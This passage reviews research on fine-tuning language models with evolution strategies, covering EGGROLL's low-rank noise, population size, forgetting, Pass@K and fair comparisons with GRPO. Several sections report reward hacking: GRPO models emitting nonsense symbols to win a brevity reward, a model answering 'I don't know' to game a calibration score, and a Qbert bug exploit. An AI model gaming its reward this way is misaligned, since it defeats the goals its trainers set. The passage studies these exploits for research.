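A GPU works fastest when it loads a weight from memory once and uses it for many inputs. Qiu and colleagues therefore had each perturbed copy answer many problems before moving on to the next copy. If every answer in a batch came from a different copy, the GPU would have to load a different set of weights for each answer and would use each weight for only one input.

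Sarkar and colleagues solved this problem with a method called EGGROLL. Most weights in a language model belong to matrices. For a matrix M with m rows and n columns, ordinary ES draws a full matrix of noise. EGGROLL instead draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with only r columns, and uses

E = ABᵀ/√r.

The factor 1/√r keeps the variance of each entry at 1 for any r. With r = 1, a perturbation of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

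For an input x, the perturbed layer computes

(M + σE)x = Mx + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀx).

Computing Mx takes the most computation, but the matrix is the same for every copy, so the GPU can do it for the whole batch at once. The correction needs only two multiplications by thin matrices per copy. EGGROLL therefore processed text at up to 91% of the speed at which the model simply generates answers. For large populations, it was more than a hundred times faster than ordinary ES.

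A single perturbation with r = 1 is very restricted, because all of its rows are multiples of one another. The update isn't restricted in this way, because it adds up many perturbations. Take two of them:

[3, −1; 6, −2] and [1, 1; −1, −1].

In the first matrix, the second row is twice the first row, and in the second matrix, it is minus the first row. Their sum is [4, 0; 5, −3], whose rows are not multiples of each other. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows, and N perturbations of rank r give an update of rank up to Nr. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix therefore needs at least 4,096 perturbations of rank 1 for a full-rank update. Sarkar and colleagues used enough perturbations for a full-rank update in all their main experiments.

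EGGROLL did better than OpenAI's version of ES on seven of 16 reinforcement learning tasks with small networks, about equally well on seven and worse on two. Sarkar and colleagues then fine-tuned RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. After the same training time on one GPU, the model with 1.5 billion weights solved 35% of Countdown problems when trained with EGGROLL and 23% when trained with GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on that GPU, compared with 64 for GRPO.

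Part of this advantage comes from the choice of model. A transformer, the usual design for language models, stores information about every earlier token as it generates text, which takes up memory that could hold more copies of the model. A recurrent model stores only a fixed-size summary of those tokens. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned transformers from the Qwen family, EGGROLL and GRPO performed similarly.

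### A language model made of integers

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small recurrent language model from scratch, with every weight an 8-bit integer. It had six layers of width 256 and no activation functions, so its only nonlinearity came from clipping values outside the 8-bit range. Such a model has no usable gradient without a workaround like the straight-through estimator, but ES uses only the model's score.

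The model learned to predict text one character at a time. Its score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text, where lower is better and 8 would mean it had learned nothing. Trained on a single GPU with 1,048,576 perturbations per update, it reached 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained with backpropagation in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, reached 3.58.

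The transformer is a weak baseline because it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and on only 16 text sequences per update. EGGROLL used the same 16 sequences but about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The experiment shows that ES can train an integer network from scratch and that extra computation can partly make up for small batches of data, but it doesn't show that ES is a better way to train language models.

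Integer weights may be more useful in models that already exist. Sarkar and colleagues rounded the weights of a 7-billion-weight RWKV-7 model to 8-bit integers, and the rounded model solved none of the GSM8K test problems. They then used EGGROLL to train it to match the original model's predictions, after which it solved some of the problems.

### Does the restricted noise do any harm?

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, September 2026) examined what EGGROLL loses by using products of thin matrices. Ordinary ES follows the gradient of the smoothed objective on average, but this depends on the noise being Gaussian, which ABᵀ is not. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a fitness function from cosines, with a peak at zero, on which EGGROLL moves away from the peak in one direction when r = 1 but towards it when r = 2.

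That example uses very large noise, with σ = 1. For small noise, the extra error is proportional to σ²/r, and it vanishes completely if the fitness is a quadratic function of the weights. The restricted noise also makes each update slightly less accurate. For a square matrix of width w, it raises the variance by a factor of about

1 + 4/(rw).

At a width of 4,096 and r = 1, the increase is only 0.098%.

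In their experiments with language models, raising r from 1 to 8 brought no consistent improvement and made each round 12% to 25% slower. Raising the size of the noise, σ, from 0.001 to 0.004 had a much larger effect, reducing the average reward by 70% to 100% in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.

### Noise that shrinks as the network grows

The distance that noise moves the weights helps explain why its size matters so much. If each of d weights receives noise of size σ, the weight vector moves by about σ√d. With σ = 0.001, this distance is 1 for a million weights and 84 for 7 billion.

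Sarkar and colleagues analysed ES as d grows. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the distance between the perturbed copies and the current weights approaches zero, and the fitness is nearly linear over that distance. They proved that, under some conditions on the fitness, the expected ES update then approaches the ordinary gradient.

If σ shrinks more slowly, ES can move in the wrong direction even when the fitness is smooth. Suppose the fitness is

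w₁ − ½ · w₁ · (w₂² + w₃² + … + w_d²),

and all the weights are currently zero. The slope for w₁ is then 1, so raising w₁ improves the policy. Noise makes each squared weight equal to σ² on average, so the slope of the smoothed objective is

1 − ½ · (d − 1) · σ².

With σ = 0.001, this is 0.9995 for a thousand weights, about 0.5 for a million and about −1 for 4 million. In the last case ES lowers w₁, which helps the noisy copies but makes the noise-free network worse.

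For 7 billion weights, the same formula gives about −3,500. ES has worked on models of that size with σ = 0.001, so the fitness of a pretrained language model must curve far less in most directions than it does in this example. Sarkar and colleagues' theorem describes a limit, and a designer can't use it to choose σ for a particular model.

### Steps that the noise never reaches

The theorem allows the fitness to jump, but requires it to be smooth in some small region around the current weights. A non-differentiable cost such as a count usually meets this condition because it is constant in that region. But its gradient there is zero, so the ES update approaches zero as the noise shrinks.

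A larger network doesn't make a step in the cost easier to reach. The noise moves the weights a long way in total, but its size along any single direction is still σ. If σ is much smaller than the distance to the nearest step, the noise almost never crosses it. The designer may therefore have to choose between noise large enough to damage the model and noise too small to give any information about the cost.

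Averaging over many prompts helps because the steps for different prompts are in different places. The agent from the first section receives a penalty of 0.2 for sending a message, which it does whenever a reading exceeds its threshold. Suppose we test it on 1,000 readings spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average the penalty. Each time the threshold rises by 0.001, one more reading stops triggering a message, so the fitness rises in tiny steps with an average slope of 0.2. A perturbation of 0.02, which was too small to reach the single step in the earlier example, crosses about 20 of these steps.

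The share of correct answers on a set of problems works the same way, because different problems change from wrong to right at different weight settings. But averaging over prompts doesn't help when the cost is the same for every prompt, as with the number of connections in the network.

### Ties and population size

Finer steps also reduce the number of perturbations that an update needs. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied mirrored pairs scored by the share of correct answers on B prompts. This score moves in steps of 1/B, so both members of a pair often get the same score, and such a tie gives no information. They estimated the probability of a tie as

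1/√(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)),

where p is the model's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' results on the same prompt. The formula treats the difference between their numbers of correct answers as a normal variable with variance 2Bp(1 − p)(1 − ρ), and takes the height of its bell curve at zero. Four times as many prompts should therefore halve the number of ties.

Cho and Han checked this on GSM8K using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. The last column shows how many pairs are needed for at least a 95% chance that at least one is not a tie.

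| Prompts | Ties predicted | Ties measured | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 40% | 4 |
| 8 | 28% | 29% | 3 |
| 16 | 19% | 19% | 2 |
| 32 | 14% | 13% | 2 |

A smoother reward removes the ties. Cross-entropy training scores the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which changes with almost any change in the weights. This is why earlier work had succeeded with a single pair. However, backpropagation can also handle this reward, so ES is not needed for it.

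Small populations had often failed with right-or-wrong rewards, and Cho and Han traced the failure to standardising the scores. Ties don't fully explain it, because with 16 prompts and two pairs, both pairs tie only about 4% of the time, yet training still collapsed. Suppose the first pair differs by 0.25 and the second pair ties. Their mean is 0.125, so the standardised values are +1 and −1. The values would be the same if the first pair differed by only 0.06. A small, possibly accidental difference therefore causes as large an update as a big one. The update also moves the weights against the second pair's noise, although a tie gives no reason to do so.

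Without standardisation, two pairs were enough for the 1.5-billion-weight model to reach about 55% on GSM8K. A model with 0.5 billion weights no longer collapsed but didn't improve. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that a weaker model needs more copies. On GSM8K, its 0.5-billion-weight model got worse late in training with populations of 8 or 16 and kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, results differed much less between populations of 16, 32 and 64.

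### Why so few perturbations can be enough

Even without ties, 30 perturbations give a very inaccurate estimate of a gradient with billions of entries. An earlier section gave √(d/n) as the ratio of the random part of an update to the useful part, for d weights and n perturbations. For 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the ratio is about 15,000. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports the same ratio in fine-tuning, where ES moves the model 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in the direction of improvement.

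Its explanation is that irrelevant movement does little harm as long as it is too short for curvature to matter. The update can improve the model even when every perturbed copy is worse than the original. For example, suppose the original solves 60% of problems, one copy solves 51%, and the copy with the opposite perturbation solves 49%. Both copies are worse than the original, but the difference between them still shows which direction is better.

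The update is also much shorter than a perturbation, because averaging partly cancels the random parts. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, its length is about

(0.0005/0.001)/√30 = 0.09

times that of a perturbation. If the damage grows with the square of the distance, a single update does less than 1% of the damage that each copy suffers. A perturbation that costs the model 10 percentage points would then correspond to an update that costs about 0.08, which a small useful movement can outweigh.

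Kaya and Hashemi's experiments fit this explanation. They replaced EGGROLL's mirrored pairs with single perturbations and compared each copy's score with the average of the others. For example, if four copies solve 50%, 52%, 54% and 60% of the problems, the last one scores 8 points above the average of the other three. Using single perturbations allowed twice as many different perturbations for the same number of tests, which roughly halved the squared error of the update. Yet with equal numbers of tests and updates, 13 of 14 comparisons showed no clear difference in final performance.

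Using the saved tests for additional updates worked much better, so the number of updates evidently mattered more than their accuracy. This produced a significant gain in 11 of the 14 comparisons in the same training time. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights improved from 44.7% to 52.8% on 500 competition-style problems, after an average of 523 updates instead of 200 in about 29 hours.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues instead that searching all the weights directly is ineffective and unstable, because nearly all of each update is at right angles to the useful direction. It proposes searching a much smaller space that contains directions relevant to the task. The paper is right about the direction of the updates, but the results on models with up to 14 billion weights show that such updates can still work well if they are short enough.

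Small populations may work only because these models are already trained. When Sarkar and colleagues trained their integer model from scratch, a population of two did much worse than large ones, even with the same text. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few directions in weight space, an idea similar to the effective dimension that Salimans and colleagues proposed for smaller networks.

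### Rewarding a model for knowing what it knows

ES can also optimise a score that depends on several separate answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether the answer was correct. A wrong answer with an honest "no" earned as much as a correct answer with a mistaken "no".

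This score is hard to optimize with backpropagation because no chain of derivatives connects the two conversations. Supervised training can teach the model to say "yes" for questions it has answered correctly, but the error in the second conversation can't change how it answers in the first. ES perturbs the weights once, runs both conversations and needs only the total score.

Park and colleagues measured the result with

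d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" for questions it answers correctly, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" for those it gets wrong. A model that always says "yes" gains nothing from this, because both rates rise together. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the hit rate stayed at 58% while the false alarm rate fell from 50% to 23%, which raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93.

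| Training method | d′, 1.5 billion weights | Correct answers | d′, 3 billion weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% | 0.29 | 35.7% |
| Supervised | 0.40 | 38.8% | – | – |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 0.38 | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 0.87 | 35.0% |
| ES | 0.93 | 41.9% | 1.02 | 51.2% |

ES achieved the highest d′ at both sizes, but GRPO came fairly close. The objective rules out only plain backpropagation, because a policy gradient can use the joint result of the two conversations as a reward for the tokens in each, as with other non-differentiable rewards.

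The reward had to include a point for correct answers. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to the factual questions and then truthfully report that it didn't know.

They also tested whether the model had only learned which topics in the training questions it was good at. They first taught the 1.5-billion-weight model invented facts, about half of which it could then recall, and then used ES to train it to judge its knowledge of ordinary trivia only. On the invented facts, d′ still rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

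## 2026: how models trained by evolution strategies and by gradients differ

Two models with the same accuracy on a task can still differ in other ways. One may have lost skills it had before training, or it may keep repeating a wrong answer to a question that the other eventually gets right after more attempts. In 2026 several groups looked for such differences between language models fine-tuned with ES and with GRPO.

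### Lost skills after learning Countdown

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the ES method of Qiu and colleagues to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The table gives each method's best accuracy in percent.

| Task | Qwen, ES | Qwen, GRPO | Llama, ES | Llama, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
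| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, mostly by 3 or 4 points. The largest gap was on Countdown with the Llama model, where ES reached less than half of GRPO's accuracy.

While the Qwen model was learning Countdown, Abdi and colleagues also tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. With ES, the Countdown score was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

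After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from the original model as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES changed most of them. Abdi and colleagues concluded that these large and widespread changes cause the forgetting. However, their evidence is a correlation, measured in one model and on one earlier skill, and their version of GRPO, unlike ES, included a small penalty for departing from the original model.

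### A random walk through four billion weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, worked out how far ES drifts in directions that don't affect the training task. The random parts of its updates don't cancel completely, and over many updates they add up to a random walk, whose squared length is about

α²Td/N,

where α is the step size, T the number of updates, d the number of weights and N the population size. A gradient method takes no step in a direction where the gradient is zero.

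Hoy and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4.02 billion weights, using α = 0.00075 and N = 30. For 100 updates on Countdown, the formula gives a distance of 87. They measured 87.3 for ES and 1.0 for GRPO. After 100 updates on each of four tasks in turn, the formula gives 174, and they measured 173. A typical weight moves only about 0.0014 in the first 100 updates, but the total is large because there are so many weights. Each perturbed copy is about 95 units from the current model. The model moves about that far in 100 updates and would move twice that far in 500.

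ES and GRPO changed the weights in almost unrelated directions. Yet when Hoy and colleagues interpolated linearly between the ES and GRPO weights, accuracy never collapsed, and the intermediate models were often as good as the two trained ones. Most of the distance between the two solutions therefore seems irrelevant to the training tasks.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* supports this with a different test. In its four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. The researchers then undid the changes, starting with the smallest, and accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable until they had undone the great majority.

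A direction that is irrelevant to Countdown may still matter for other skills. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and reading comprehension, one after another. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. The score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. As the model learned the three later tasks, its Countdown score, averaged over three runs, fell from 74.5% to 64.9% with ES and rose from 69.2% to 70.5% with GRPO. In a single run with a Llama model, the Countdown score fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

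### Why the studies disagree about forgetting

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found no general forgetting in three models trained on GSM8K and tested on five other tasks. Averaged over those tasks, the accuracy of single answers changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points with ES, and by a slightly better +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 with GRPO. The paper suggests that the model in Abdi and colleagues' experiment had overfitted its training set of only 200 problems.

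A small training set can't be the whole explanation. *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) also used 200 problems. Its 3-billion-weight Qwen model lost earlier skills after ES training on Countdown, but showed no pronounced average loss after ES training on GSM8K or on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems. GRPO training also caused forgetting. After GRPO training on ProofWriter, the model lost a considerable part of its accuracy on GSM8K.

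Population size made a large difference. The next table shows changes in percentage points after training on Countdown, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the standard deviation of the change in earlier skills.

| ES version | Countdown | Six earlier skills | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 | 4.7 |
| Population 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 | 1.9 |
| Population 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 | 1.8 |
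| Population 30, pulled back | +43.8 | −1.0 | 2.4 |

According to the random-walk formula, a population of 128 instead of 30 should roughly halve the distance the weights move, and it did. But it also takes over four times as many tests per update. Schweighofer and colleagues' cheaper solution, in the last row, pulls the weights θ slightly back towards the original weights θ₀ after each update:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀).

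With λ = 10 and the usual step size of 0.0005, the pull removes 0.5% of the accumulated change at each update. The random walk then levels off at about the distance it would reach in 100 updates without the pull. The pull adds only 1% to 2% to the running time.

How much a model forgets doesn't depend only on how far its weights move. Even with a population of 256, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO but changed the model's output on earlier tasks by about the same amount.

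Chance probably explains part of the disagreement. With a population of 30, the drop in GSM8K score averaged 9.5 points with a standard deviation of 11.5, so forgetting might be severe in one run and almost absent in the next. The result also depends on when training stops. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8% in the first 300 updates and later returned to its original level. Abdi and colleagues tracked HellaSwag accuracy in one model, so their result shows that ES can cause forgetting but not how often it does.

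The number of updates also matters. Hoy and colleagues saw much larger losses with 300 updates per task than with 100. Population size can't explain why Abdi and colleagues found forgetting and the GSM8K study did not, because they used nearly the same number of copies (30 and 32). Model size made no significant difference in Schweighofer and colleagues' tests. The noise scale might matter, because these experiments set the step size to half of it, so more noise also means a longer random walk. None of these studies seems to have measured forgetting at several noise scales with everything else fixed.

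### Finding a correct answer in many attempts

Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers generate n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from n. If 3 of 10 answers are correct, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so Pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, here 30%.

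One model can score higher than another on Pass@1 but lower on Pass@K. Suppose a test has two problems. The first model always solves one problem and never the other, so its Pass@K is 50% for every K. The second model solves each problem on 40% of attempts, so its Pass@1 is 40%, but its Pass@2 is 64% and its Pass@8 is 98%.

GRPO and ES differ in this way, though less dramatically. The percentages below come from *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. The first three models were trained on GSM8K, and their scores are averages over GSM8K and five other tasks. The last was trained on harder mathematics, and its scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

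| Model | Pass@1: original | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: original | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO had the best Pass@1 with all four models, and ES had the best Pass@32. The leads were small, and ES may have kept its coverage partly because it learned less. After ES training, the 7-billion-weight model's single answers were slightly worse than before.

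*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that ES adds to what a model can solve. It compares an ES-trained Qwen2.5-Math model with a public model that another group trained by a gradient method. Across three mathematics tests, the ES-trained model gained 84 problems that the original model had failed and lost 24 that the original had solved. The gradient-trained model gained 52 and lost 106. On more than a quarter of those 106, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

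The cause is less clear. One possible cause is that a policy gradient tends to concentrate the model on a few of the sampled answers that scored well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* points instead to the variety among ES's perturbed copies. If one copy solves a problem 80% of the time and another 20%, sampling one answer from each gives at least one correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 75% for two answers from a single model that is right half the time. But the user gets only the final model, not the population of copies, and the paper's proof that this model keeps the advantage depends on conditions that may not hold.

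Another possible cause is greedy decoding, which Hayes and colleagues used in their version of ES, because the score then doesn't reward the model for making its most probable answer even more probable. They also sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. A model that GRPO has made very confident might recover some variety at a higher temperature, so a simple control would be to use the best temperature for each method.

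Higher coverage is most useful when a computer can check the answers, as with many programming problems. Without a checker, one can still take a vote and use the most common answer. Hayes and colleagues found that the ES-trained models also overtook the gradient-trained ones under voting as the number of answers grew.

One can also use the two methods one after the other. Training the DeepSeek model with ES for the first half of the updates and GRPO for the second half gave a Pass@1 of 52.3%, close to that of the better method alone, and a Pass@32 of 79.2%, higher than either method alone. But with the Llama model, the same order gave a Pass@32 of 76.5%, lower than GRPO alone.

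### Training a model to be brief

Qiu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to give shorter answers. The reward depended on length and didn't directly measure correctness, so a model could earn a high reward with a short, useless answer.

They compared each model's reward with its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much its output probabilities have changed and is zero if they haven't. GRPO can subtract β times this divergence from its objective. The table gives averages and standard deviations over four runs, leaving out models that exploited the reward.

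| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Exploited the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

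With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced a few nonsensical symbols instead of words. ES never did, even with no penalty. Qiu and colleagues found that the best ES models earned more reward with less divergence than the best GRPO models. Results also varied much less between ES runs than between GRPO runs.

### Is ES harder to exploit?

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES optimises the average score of a whole distribution of perturbed models. An exploit that works only at one precise setting of the weights would fail in most of the copies, so ES would not converge on it. Experiments with small networks had already shown that ES tends to find weights that tolerate noise. But averaging protects only against fragile exploits. If answering in symbols still works after the weights change a little, the perturbed copies also earn the reward, and averaging their scores does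 not discourage the exploit.

They also suggest a second explanation, that ES may never have found the exploit. GRPO samples every token at random, so it will occasionally produce a strange symbol, and if that symbol earns a high reward, the next update makes it more likely. ES with greedy decoding produces the symbol only if a perturbation makes it the model's most probable output. The conciseness experiment can't show which explanation is right.

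Models trained with ES do exploit rewards in other settings. Park and colleagues' model learned to answer "I don't know", and another exploited a bug in the Atari game Qbert. Both exploits evidently still worked under the noise. The conciseness result is also based on few runs. None of the eight ES runs in the table produced an exploit, but the true rate could still be as high as about 30%.

A direct test would start from a GRPO model that answers in symbols, add the noise that ES uses and measure the reward of the perturbed copies. If the reward collapses, the exploit is fragile and the explanation holds for this case. If the reward stays high, ES could have settled on the exploit too. The explanation also makes two predictions that are easy to check. ES should abandon the exploit if it continues training from that model, and it should exploit the reward more often when σ is much smaller.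 To show that the effect is general, researchers would have to repeat these tests on several tasks with known loopholes, such as programming tests that a program can pass without solving the problem, and give GRPO and ES an equal chance of finding each loophole.

### What a fair comparison has to match

Comparisons of ES and GRPO depend on whether the experiment holds generated tokens or computation equal. ES needs one forward pass through the model for each generated token. GRPO also has to process the finished answer forward and backward, which brings its total to the equivalent of at least four forward passes per token, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). GRPO therefore uses about four times as much computation as ES to generate the same number of tokens, so ES can generate about four times as many tokens with equal computation.

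Studies differ in what they hold equal when comparing ES with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of answers on Countdown, while *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* matched computation by using 32 ES copies for every 8 GRPO answers. Hoy and colleagues matched neither answers nor computation. For each task, ES generated 600,000 answers in 100 updates and GRPO about 40,000, so ES used 3.7 times as much computation. With 300 updates, it used 11 times as much. Hoy and colleagues' results show that ES can match GRPO's accuracy, but not that it does so with the same amount of computation.

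Methods that use equal computation can take different amounts of time, because a GPU may run at very different speeds when it generates text and when it trains. The simplest solution is to give each method the same hardware for the same number of hours. Kaya and Hashemi compared their two versions of ES this way, and nine of the gains remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Comparisons of ES with GRPO could use the same design.

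Memory also affects speed. In *How Low Can You Go*, GRPO's backward pass needed between 1.6 and 10.4 gigabytes for every four answers on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On a 24-gigabyte card, GRPO couldn't fit even four answers at a time for three of the four models, while a method that uses only forward passes could run between 10 and 71 at once. ES therefore has a larger advantage in comparisons on small cards than on large ones. Reporting both is best because users have different hardware.

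Total compute should include tuning. Hoy and colleagues tried three settings for ES and four for GRPO, so their tuning was roughly balanced. If ES works with the same settings on every model, as it did in Qiu and colleagues' Countdown runs, its total compute compares better with GRPO's than the final runs alone suggest.

The choice of GRPO baseline can matter more than any of this. On Countdown with the 1-billion-weight Llama model, Abdi and colleagues' ES score was within 2 points of Qiu and colleagues', but their GRPO score was 37.6%, compared with Qiu and colleagues' 14.9%. ES therefore looks slightly better than GRPO in Qiu and colleagues' study and far worse in Abdi and colleagues'.
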